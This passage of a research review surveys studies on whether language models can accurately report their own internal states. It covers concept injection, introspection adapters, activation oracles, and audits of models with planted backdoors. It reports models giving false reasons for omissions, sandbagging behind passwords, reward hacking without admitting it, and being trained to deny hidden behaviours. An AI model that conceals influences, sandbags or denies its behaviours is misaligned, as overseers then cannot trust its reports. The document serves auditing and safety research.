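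In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations to detect omissions in its reasoning. They trained a classifier on reasoning that others had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Its accuracy averaged 75% across five data sets from a Qwen3 model, compared with 57.5% for a language model that read only the text and 50% for guessing. The labels do not separate cues the model did not notice from cues it noticed but left out, so the classifier does not separate them either.

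The closest evidence on false accounts comes from Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which nearly always included Einstein. They then inserted a one-sentence instruction to leave Einstein out into the model's own chain of thought, with a reason that was either extreme (the model hates humans) or plausible (pseudoscientists have misused his name). Across 50 such lists, the share that included the expected item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%. The table shows how often the models gave the inserted reason as their own when asked why the item was missing.

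| Model | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

In most other cases the models gave an unrelated reason, such as a wish to represent a range of fields. At least one reply accurately described the inserted sentence, so the model could still read it when it answered. Qwen3-235B reported the influence much more often when the reason was plausible, which also suggests that it was often able to report the influence but did so less when the reason was embarrassing. Hao and colleagues found that activations associated with flattery and deception were strong while the models gave their false explanations. This is consistent with concealment but does not establish that the models intended to deceive.

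The rates may make the models look worse than they are. The researchers apparently asked the follow-up question whenever they had inserted a sentence, even if the model had named the item anyway and had no omission to explain. A model may also avoid repeating that it hates humans because its training discourages such statements, whatever the question. And "Why didn't you mention Einstein?" asks for a reason for leaving him out, not whether something in the model's reasoning had told it to. The replies are therefore better evidence that models invent explanations than that they would deny the influence if asked about it directly.

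## Reports about concepts planted in a model's activations

Hao and colleagues planted the instruction that made their models leave Einstein off a list, so they knew the reason for the omission. But they planted it as text, which a model could find by rereading its own reasoning. Researchers can also plant an idea directly in a model's activations and leave the prompt unchanged. They still know what a correct report should mention, but the model can't get the answer from the prompt. If the model reports the idea when it is planted and reports nothing otherwise, the report must depend on the activations.

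### Lindsey's concept-injection experiment

Jack Lindsey introduced this technique, called concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, and tested it on nine Claude models. To make a vector for "bread", he gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words, so that what remained mostly represented bread. In a separate conversation, he added this vector at the same layer:

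new activations = original activations + strength × vector for "bread"

In that conversation, Lindsey first told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on some trials but not others. Lindsey then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. The vector was added from just before this question until the end of the model's reply.

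A second model graded the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, name the right concept, and report an injected thought before mentioning the concept. The last rule excludes replies in which the model worked out the concept from its own text. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence where it made no sense, and only then changed its answer.

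Under these rules, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The other seven models did worse, and the more capable of those seven were not consistently better. None of the nine gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. Base models, which have had only the first stage of training, gave false alarms at least as often as they succeeded. Lindsey ran these tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 20% may not apply to current Claude models.

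To check whether the vectors simply made Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes, Lindsey injected them while asking it unrelated questions whose answer was no. It did not answer yes any more often. In case the model was claiming to detect a thought only so that it could talk about the injected concept, he also told it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. The explanation at the start helps a great deal. When he left it out and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept.

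### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lindsey required a model both to notice the injection and to name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured noticing and naming separately in two large open models, using 821 concepts.

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
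| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The ranges cover different injection layers. The rows are only roughly comparable, because Lederman and Mahowald excluded incoherent replies while Lindsey counted them as failures. Thirty trials are too few to rule out occasional false alarms, since a model with a 10% false alarm rate would still have a 4% chance of giving none. False alarms may therefore explain the lowest detection rates, but the highest are far too high to be explained this way.

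When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. The wrong answers were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. A model with partial access to the injected concept should make related mistakes, such as "toast" for "bread".

Qwen's correct guesses also came later than its wrong ones, which appeared about 12 words into the reply on average. The correct ones appeared after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, when the vector had already been influencing the text for some time. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped adding the vector at the end of the prompt, Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but with later injection layers it mentioned the concept much less. A "bread" vector tends to make a model talk about bread anyway, so naming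 the concept is weaker evidence of introspection than noticing the injection. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a person gets a real signal that something has happened and then makes up an explanation of what it was.

Some of the detections probably came from a tendency to say yes. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a layer where the two rates differed clearly, it claimed to feel that it had hands on 29% of trials, and on 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injection in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so the bias can't explain all of the detections at that layer.

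In small models, the apparent ability to detect injected concepts may come entirely from a general tendency to say yes after an injection. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to say yes both to the question about injected thoughts and to unrelated questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" They acknowledge that larger models may not have this problem.

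### How the detection works

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. They added vectors at layer 37 of 62 and, as in the study of addition, broke the model's later computation into features. Some features in layers 45 to 61, which they call gates, make the model answer no by default. An injection activates many other features in the layers just after it, each of which responds to particular kinds of change. Together, these features suppress the gates, so the model can answer yes.

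The researchers tested this by resetting the gates to the values they would have had without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, although the vector was still there. When they copied the gates' suppressed values into runs without an injection, the model falsely reported an injection in up to 25.1% of those runs. To test naming separately, they began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, so that it only had to name the concept. Resetting the gates then reduced correct answers only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so naming depends mostly on other parts of the model.

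Macar and colleagues also found evidence against a simple bias towards answering yes. If a single direction in the activations produced that answer, then adding "bread minus justice" and adding "justice minus bread" should have opposite effects, and at most one of them should trigger a detection. Yet among 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both versions triggered a detection in 23.3% of cases. The model also detected "trees" on 97% of trials and "monuments" on none, so detection does depend on the concept's content, even if the model can't name it.

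The ability appears to come from later training. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about 40% of the time, both with and without one. In the published copies of OLMo 3.1 32B from each stage of training, the two rates differed only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Part of this training may also hide the ability. Removing the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised detection at a lower injection strength from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Some denials may therefore be stock answers that the model learned when its developers trained it to say it has no thoughts.

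This analysis replaced parts of the model with a substitute that may not reproduce the original computation exactly. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, avoided this problem by studying the models' own attention heads, which draw information from earlier tokens. They injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or nowhere, and asked the model which token they had altered. They read the answer from the first output token, so they didn't need a second model to grade it.

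Three open models found the right token 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers tested each model only on concepts it had located well in earlier trials. Llama 3.1 8B also gave many false alarms. With one set of labels, it correctly answered "none" on only 13.3% of the runs without an injection.

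Zou and colleagues found that a group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers affects whether the model reports a change, and that one or two heads in a later layer help select the position it reports. When they made the later heads attend to a different token, that token became the most common answer. This is direct evidence that the report depends on information the model retrieves from a particular place in its activations.

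### Whether detecting an anomaly counts as introspection

Singh and colleagues accept that some models can detect injections but deny that this establishes introspection in a strong sense, for which they set two conditions. The test must require privileged access, so that nobody could get the answer from the input alone. The report must also come from second-order computation, in which one internal state represents something about another, such as an abnormal change in it.

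Experiments that ask models to predict labels derived from their own activations fail the first condition. Singh and colleagues had shown this for sentences about right and wrong actions, and they found the same problem in an experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting facts. In that experiment, a prompt might contain evidence that the capital of France is Rome, and the model had to predict which of three levels its internal support for Paris, or for Rome, had reached. Two large open models were right 42% to 54% of the time. A simple classifier matched or beat them in all four comparisons, with 50% to 57% accuracy, although its only input was the model's initial representation of two words, such as "France" and "Rome".

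Concept injection meets the first condition, because the text is the same with and without the injected vector. The second condition is much harder to test. Suppose a mechanism in the model raises the probability of "my activations were altered" whenever the model's activations are unusually large. The model's reports would be accurate and would depend on its internal state, but the mechanism might just be a trigger, like a thermostat that turns on the heating without representing the temperature as a fact about the room.

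Singh and colleagues added a condition they call "gaslight" to find out what the models were detecting. They injected nothing, but began the prompt with a series of sentences insisting on a concept, such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi." When the models could choose only between an injection and nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these trials as injections. The researchers then added a third choice, a manipulated prompt. The table gives Llama's answers under one of the two wordings they tried.

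| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injected thought" | Answered "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After an injection, Llama attributed the effect to the prompt almost as often as it reported an injected thought. Under the other wording, it did no better than chance and tended to answer "injected thought" regardless of what had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect something unusual, but that there is no evidence they detect a change to their activations in particular.

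The table is less damaging than this suggests. Llama reported an injected thought more than twice as often after an injection as after a manipulated prompt, so its answers contained some information about which had occurred. It also answered "nothing" on 55% of the trials where the prompt contained an explicit instruction to be obsessed with something. Noticing that instruction only required reading the prompt, so Llama was probably bad at the task as a whole, and its errors are an uncertain guide to what it can detect internally. Singh and colleagues caution that the models might have introspective abilities that this test missed, and that a model could pass the test without meeting their second condition.

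The two sides also disagree about what to call introspection. Lindsey requires that a report be accurate, that it depend on the model's internal state, and that this dependence run through an internal route, not through the model's own text. He also requires that the model first register the state internally, but admits he has tested this only indirectly. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can meet such requirements, as long as the change doesn't simply push the model towards a particular answer. On this view, the gates and attention heads are good evidence of a limited kind of introspection. Singh and colleagues can reply that the same components could belong to an elaborate trigger. They would be more impressed if a model used the signal for other purposes, such as lowering its confidence in an answer.

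### Changes that models fail to report

Ferrara found a hint of such an effect in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. He altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion weights by setting parts of them to zero, scaling them, adding noise, or replacing them, then asked the models whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the models' answers separated the two with a score of 0.5007, almost exactly the 0.5 expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer every time, but its stated confidence was lower after an alteration and separated the runs with a score of 0.647. That could mean the model drew on a signal about its own state, or only that damaged activations make any answer less certain.

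Probes detected the alterations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in the two models Ferrara tested this way. The models therefore had the information but lacked a way to turn it into a correct answer. This doesn't contradict Lindsey's result, because Ferrara never injected a concept and his models were much smaller than Qwen3-235B. He also required answers in a fixed data format, which may have contributed to the failure. In Macar and colleagues' experiments, a rigid format suppressed detection in Gemma 3 27B but not in Qwen3-235B.

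The layer at which researchers make the change can matter as much as the model they test. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) changed OLMo 3 32B's activations on one of nine numbered sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The model was right 89.6% of the time when the change was at layer 0 but 37.7% of the time when it was at layer 6, so testing only layer 6 would have seriously underestimated its ability.

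This was a base model, but base models failed at detection in Macar and colleagues' experiments. The results probably differ because detection requires a threshold for how unusual the activations must be before the model answers yes, whereas choosing among nine sentences only requires picking the one that stands out most.

Rubin and colleagues also give a reason to interpret the high score cautiously. A probe trained on the model's activations at the end of the prompt identified the altered sentence 99.1% of the time. A probe was already right 37.2% of the time when the model's weights were still random. The architecture alone carries a trace of the change to later tokens, so a model doesn't need a special monitoring mechanism to make the trace available. But the model still has to learn to use the trace. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the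 model's answers were no better than guessing.

The kind of vector may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. Zou and colleagues' models did worse than chance at locating random vectors of the same size as their concept vectors. Half of Rubin and colleagues' trials used random vectors, and OLMo must have located at least 79% of those to reach 89.6% overall. But their vectors at layer 0 were four times as large as the model's typical activations there, which may have made any change easy to find. Success at that strength is weak evidence that a model could notice the much subtler differences that arise in normal use.

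### From planted states to ordinary ones

A planted concept is also unusually easy to name, because Lindsey makes the vector from the model's activations as it prepares to talk about that word. The features that add 6 and 9, or the stored weight that Samsa puts on price, have no ready-made name. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses the small set of reportable representations that Anthropic found in a model's intermediate layers. If injected concepts mostly enter this set, a model's success at reporting them would be little evidence that it can report the processing outside the set.

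In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey asked a model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, then replaced its answer with a random, unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. If he injected the "bread" vector into its activations for the earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended, and it sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting a different word's vector, or injecting "bread" only after the answer, had much less effect. The model therefore seems to have used its earlier computations, as well as the text, to judge whether an answer was its own. Models could use this ability in ordinary conversations, where users sometimes attribute words to them that they didn't say. But the invented reasons show that a model can use its earlier activations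 and still explain them wrongly.

A model's failure to report a planted state is no better evidence of what it can report about its normal processing than a success is. A model that doesn't notice noise in layer 20 might still report a preference it has learned, as Atkinson and colleagues' Qwen3-32B did, because training gave it that preference to use but never exposed it to artificial noise. To learn what a model can report about its normal processing, researchers need to test it on ordinary states whose true values they can look up.

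Geiping proposes such states and calls the ability to report them proprioception, after the human sense of where one's limbs are. Many current models contain groups of small networks called "experts", and only a few experts in each group process each token. One of his questions is which expert ranked highest in layer 17 for the word "cat". The software can record the answer, the model makes this choice on every token without any interference, and the text gives no direct sign of it. In a layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a random guess would be right about once in 256 tries. Geiping does not expect models to answer such questions by default, because ordinary training never shows a model which experts it used.

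## Training models to report what they have learned

Training on correct reports made Plunkett and colleagues' models much better at stating the preferences of invented shoppers, but it barely helped GPT-3 to state its classification rules. Both experiments needed correct answers to train on, but nobody has a full list of what ordinary training has taught a model. Researchers therefore fine-tune many copies of one model, each with a different known habit, and train a separate adapter that makes the copies describe their habits. They then attach this adapter to copies it was not trained on.

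### Diff Interpretation Tuning

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) called their version of this method Diff Interpretation Tuning. They made 4,760 copies of a small model, each of which brings up one topic when the user's message opens with a secret code. When asked whether language models are smart, one copy compares them to star basketball players if the message starts with "Your SEP code is 432123", and answers normally if the code is missing. The researchers trained the reporting adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100.

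Training looks for the reporting adapter A with the lowest loss:

loss(A) = −(1/n) Σ log P(yᵢ | q, using M + Dᵢ + A)

Here M is the original model, Dᵢ is the small adapter that plants topic i, q is the question "What topic were you trained on?", and yᵢ is the correct answer. Only A changes during training. The question is the same for every copy and does not include the code, so the model can give the right answer only if its answer depends on Dᵢ.

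In a second experiment, each copy learned from 100 stories about one invented event, and the reporting adapter had to make it state the headline. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. These are the average scores for Qwen3-4B:

| Reporting adapter | Copies with a hidden topic | Copies trained on news stories |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news stories | 1.22 | 4.22 |
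| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter worked well on the kind of copy it had trained on and was nearly useless on the other. The topic adapter also worked with a new kind of trigger, scoring 4.66 when an invisible character replaced the code. But when Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the code, it failed on all 100 test copies of each of five models. They suggest that reporting a trigger may be harder than reporting a topic because the model would have to work backwards from whatever detects the code to the code itself, while reporting the topic only requires setting off a version of the behaviour.

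### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make a reporting adapter that would work on unfamiliar behaviours. They used a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tuned 682 copies of it to show a wider range of habits.

| Kind of behaviour | Copies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
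| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Rules of thumb | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Harmless roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |
| Obscured harmful behaviours | 56 | Builds unhealthy dependence, alongside harmless quirks |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only when given a password |

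The researchers tried to remove clues that would make the habits too easy to report. For the rules of thumb, another model rewrote the training answers to follow the rule without stating it. For the rare quirks, only 6% to 15% of the training examples showed the habit.

The researchers first trained the reporting adapter with supervised learning, as in Diff Interpretation Tuning. They asked each copy general questions, such as whether it had unusual traits that appeared only with certain prompts, and trained the adapter on first-person answers like "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead." An adapter with only this training often reports habits the model does not have.

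To reduce these false reports, Shenoy and colleagues added a second stage of training on preferences. They collected the adapter's reports on copies with the 10% of behaviours they had kept out of the first stage, and a language model scored each report from 1 to 10 for how well it matched the planted behaviour. They paired reports that scored at least 7 with others that scored at least 2 points lower, and trained the adapter to make the better report in each pair more probable. Some pairs consisted of the true description and a description of an unrelated behaviour. This stage improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of behaviour.

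The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country, and are trained to deny them. An investigating model questioned each one and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, compared with 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals. Allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient, but the limit was the same for every tool. Without the investigator, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

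Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on models unlike any in its training. Nine had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. A summary of the adapter's reports identified this behaviour 57.8% of the time, although the reports never mentioned the cipher. Another model had learned dozens of ways to exploit the biases of an automatic grader. It reported 16 of 52 such behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but never reported that their purpose was to score well.

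Shenoy and colleagues consider using a larger model the most important of their changes to Diff Interpretation Tuning. In a separate comparison of Qwen3 models, correct reports on new copies rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion. Training on more kinds of behaviour also helped. An adapter trained on one kind gave correct reports on AuditBench only 1.9% of the time, which is consistent with Goel and colleagues' failure to generalise from topics to headlines. Training on five kinds raised the rate to 10.0%, but adding more kinds did not raise it further. The number of examples mattered less. For Llama 3.3 70B, training on 40% of the behaviours gave the same performance on AuditBench as training on all of them.

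### False reports

Preference training did not solve the problem of false reports. The original Llama model had no planted behaviours, but with an adapter attached it often described behaviours from the adapter's training set.

The clearest figures come from two models that the UK's AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag, and which ten earlier methods had failed to detect reliably. With an adapter trained on other sandbagging models, 33.0% of their answers contained a claim of some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that were not sandbagging. If one model in ten sandbagged (an invented figure), a single such answer would raise the probability that a model is sandbagging from 10% to only about 19%.

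Asking many questions would separate the two rates if innocent models all give false reports at about the same rate. Shenoy and colleagues warn that this rate may vary between models, since they measured it on a limited set and had no harmless model for comparison. The reports also got the details wrong. For instance, they described the model as answering questions about current events incorrectly when no password was given, which was the pattern in the adapter's own training examples.

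An adapter's training data affects what it reports. The researchers trained eight adapters, each on seven of the eight kinds of behaviour. Those whose training included the harmless roles correctly reported AuditBench's misaligned behaviours 25.6% of the time on average, compared with 40.5% for the one trained without those roles. With only one such adapter, some of this difference may be due to chance. But if the effect is real, an adapter trained on harmless models will tend to describe a dangerous model as harmless.

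### Side effects that nobody planted

A developer who fine-tunes a model on ordinary customer-service conversations may weaken its refusal of harmful requests without intending to. Nobody chose this behaviour, so there is no description to train a reporting adapter on. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, got round this by measuring the change afterwards. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B that other people had published, and gave each one 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. The change in a category is

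shift = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of the original model

For example, a hypothetical model whose average on cyberattacks rises from 1.4 to 2.3 has a shift of 0.9, which means it has become riskier. The researchers turned the shifts into labels from "substantially safer" to "substantially riskier" and trained reporting adapters to state them. They also designed an adapter that receives the contribution of the fine-tuning separately from that of the original weights. The table shows how often each method correctly stated whether a new model had become safer, riskier or neither.

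| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the most common training label | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Ask the fine-tuned model directly | 12.9% | 29.4% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard reporting adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
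| New adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Asking the fine-tuned models directly gave worse results than guessing at random among the three answers. Training helped a great deal, but on new categories the standard adapter still did worse than always giving the same answer. The new adapter did only 0.9 points better than always giving the same answer for Gemma. On a score that weights the three answers equally, the new adapter scored 26.3 for Gemma, below the 31.3 expected from random guessing, and 43.5 for Qwen, above the expected 32.5.

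The probe did about as well as the standard adapter, and on new categories for familiar models it beat both adapters on average. Yoshida and colleagues accept that these results show no clear practical advantage for reporting adapters over a probe. But an adapter can also describe what changed, and on that task both adapters did much better than the untrained models.

### Training the model itself to report cues and injections

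An introspection adapter is an auditing tool that developers attach to a finished model. Researchers have also changed the model itself so that it reports more in ordinary use. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained models to report the cues used in hint tests. They worried that a model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well, may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring (reward hacking) without mentioning it in its reasoning.

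The researchers collected cases in which a cue had changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 edited the reasoning to state that the cue had influenced the answer, and the researchers trained Llama on the edited text. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded Llama for following cues to wrong answers. The table gives results for cues that were absent from the edited text.

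| Training before reinforcement learning | Cue admitted, before reinforcement learning | Cue admitted, after | Answers that followed a cue without admitting it, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Admitting cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |
| Ignoring cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |

All three versions learned to follow the cues almost every time, so the difference came from how often they admitted it. The 94% covers only answers that a cue influenced, so it does not count false admissions.

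Turpin and colleagues expected admissions to rise during reinforcement learning, because a model that already mentions cues can more easily learn to exploit them by reasoning about them openly. If this is what happened, the training taught the model to use cues through its written reasoning. That makes the hacking visible, but it doesn't show that the original Llama could have reported the cues it was using silently.

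In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain trained small Llama models to find which of ten sentences had a concept injected into its activations, a task where guessing would be right 10% of the time. Averaged over many injection layers and strengths, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 60.6% in the model with 1 billion weights, from 14.4% to 34.7% with 3 billion, and from 16.8% to 28.3% with 8 billion. Training the smallest model on random vectors raised its accuracy only to 14.9%, and training it with injections always at the same layer raised it to 28.2%.

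The researchers also had the models judge which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, a task that was not in the training. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which they take as evidence of a general ability, but that is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. At the best layer and strength, the trained model was always right, while the untrained model had never exceeded 49.9%, so the skill carried over under some conditions.

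### Existing knowledge or a new interpreter

Training might make it easier for a model to report information it already has in a usable form, or it might build a new interpreter that reads the model much as an outsider would. Shenoy and colleagues favour the first explanation because very small adapters worked. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance, and adding one fixed vector more than doubled the rate of correct reports. A fixed vector can't contain descriptions of behaviours that were absent from its training, so the content of a correct report must come from the fine-tuned model. These adapters worked best around the middle layers and worse in later ones, which is consistent with Atkinson and colleagues' hypothesis that reports draw on earlier layers.

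Yoshida and colleagues' analysis gives this explanation some further support. They took pairs of fine-tuned models, one safer and one riskier than the original, and copied activations from one to the other just before the word "safer" or "riskier". Most of the effect on the answer came from the outputs of the original weights in late layers, and less from the reporting adapter. However, late layers strongly influence the next word in any task, so this doesn't show that the original model was already close to reporting the change.

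A model with privileged access should also learn to explain itself better than another model can. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this by training explainer models to predict the results of experiments on a target model. In one task, the experimenters replaced part of the target's activations while it completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", and the explainer had to predict the new output. In another, it had to predict how removing a hint would change the target's answer. The table gives the share of predictions about Qwen3-8B that were exactly correct.

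| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The advantage may come partly from similarity between the explainer and its target. In a third task, the explainers described what activates individual features of Llama 3.1 8B. The model itself scored 76.2 out of 100. Its close relative Llama 3 8B did just as well, scoring 77.0, as a near-copy did in Song and colleagues' grammar experiment. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9 at first and 74.1 after Li and colleagues improved the conversion from the smaller model's activations to its own. An explainer therefore benefits from using the same internal format as its target.

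The hint task is harder to explain this way, because the explainer can work from the text alone. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage when it trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about their own and each other's behaviour. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. The claims covered ordinary conversations and other kinds of prompt, so the task may account for the difference between the studies.

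These explainers also differ slightly from the models they explain. Li and colleagues kept the target model fixed and trained a copy. Li's essay gives the reason: training a model to describe itself can change its behaviour and make the correct descriptions out of date. Similarly, a model with an introspection adapter answers accurately only while the adapter is attached, and the version that users talk to still denies the behaviour. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) argues that developers should train this ability into the model itself.

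### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of a model to be an activation oracle, a separate interpreter that answers questions about activations taken from the original. They inserted the activations at placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about a hidden instruction, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and many required the oracle to give the words before or after the passage that produced the activations.

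The researchers then tested the oracle on activations from models whose fine-tuning it had never seen. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading activations. It did worse on details about invented people, such as their favourite foods and sports, which a model had learned in fine-tuning. Oracles for open models gave the right detail about 14% of the time when given activations from a prompt containing only the person's name. The fine-tuned models themselves did much better, answering over 80% of such questions when asked directly.

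*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can also answer by reconstructing the surrounding words from an activation, without interpreting anything beyond the text. This can't explain correct answers about the secret words, which never appeared in the text, but it could explain success on many easier questions. An oracle's failure to report a concept also doesn't prove that the concept is absent from the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots, where an oracle does not report particular concepts even though they may be present.

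### When nobody knows the right answer

Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracle often guesses wrongly, and that it answers even when its confidence is low because it was not trained to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways of estimating how far to trust an answer. When the oracle wrote its answer freely, the best guide was how often twenty attempts agreed. Turning agreement into a reliable probability required calibration on five secret words that the researchers already knew, and that calibration may be wrong for an unplanned change in behaviour. The twenty attempts could also agree on a wrong answer.

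One way to train without known answers is to have one model describe an activation in words and a second model rebuild the activation from that description. The reward increases as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) points out that this feedback measures only how well the description recovers individual activations. A description could contain enough truth to score well and still include false details. The paper therefore checks separately whether the source supports each claim in a description.

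Researchers can treat many reports as suggestions to test. If an adapter reports that a model adds errors when it corrects spelling, they can give the model misspelled text and check whether it does. Li and colleagues likewise recommend checking trained explanations against direct experiments whenever the stakes are high. These tests can expose false reports, but they don't reveal behaviours that the adapter fails to report. Shenoy and colleagues found that their adapter never gave a correct description for 6 of the 56 AuditBench models, but they knew this only because someone had planted the behaviours.

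An adapter is especially likely to miss behaviours that the model had before the adapter was trained. When Shenoy and colleagues planted two AuditBench behaviours after training an adapter, it reported them 22% and 26% of the time. When the behaviours were already in the original model throughout the adapter's training, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. Even these lower rates are an improvement, because the models never reported the behaviours without an adapter. But anything a developer has unknowingly taught a model before an audit would also be present throughout the adapter's training, so the adapter would usually fail to report it.

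## Evaluations and oversight that ask a model about itself

Developers who want to know how a model would behave usually have no reporting adapter for it, so they ask the model. Testers ask models whether they can do a task, or how they handle requests about weapons. Researchers give them personality questionnaires written for people, and developers interview new models before release. Monitors, which may be people or other models, read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. A monitor that treats the chain of thought as the reason for an action is using it as a self-report, even though it isn't an answer to a question. In Young's hint tests, even the model that acknowledged cues most often failed to mention about one in ten of those that had changed its answers.

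### What a denial is worth

This invented example shows how much an evaluator can learn from a model's answer. Suppose 10% of models have a dangerous trait, and an evaluator asks 1,000 models whether they have it. Of the models with the trait, 60% say yes, and 5% of the others mistakenly say yes too.

| | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 models with the trait | 60 | 40 |
| 900 models without it | 45 | 855 |

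Of the 895 models that answer "no", 40 have the trait. A "no" therefore lowers the chance that a model has the trait from 10% to about 4.5%, while a "yes" raises it to 57%.

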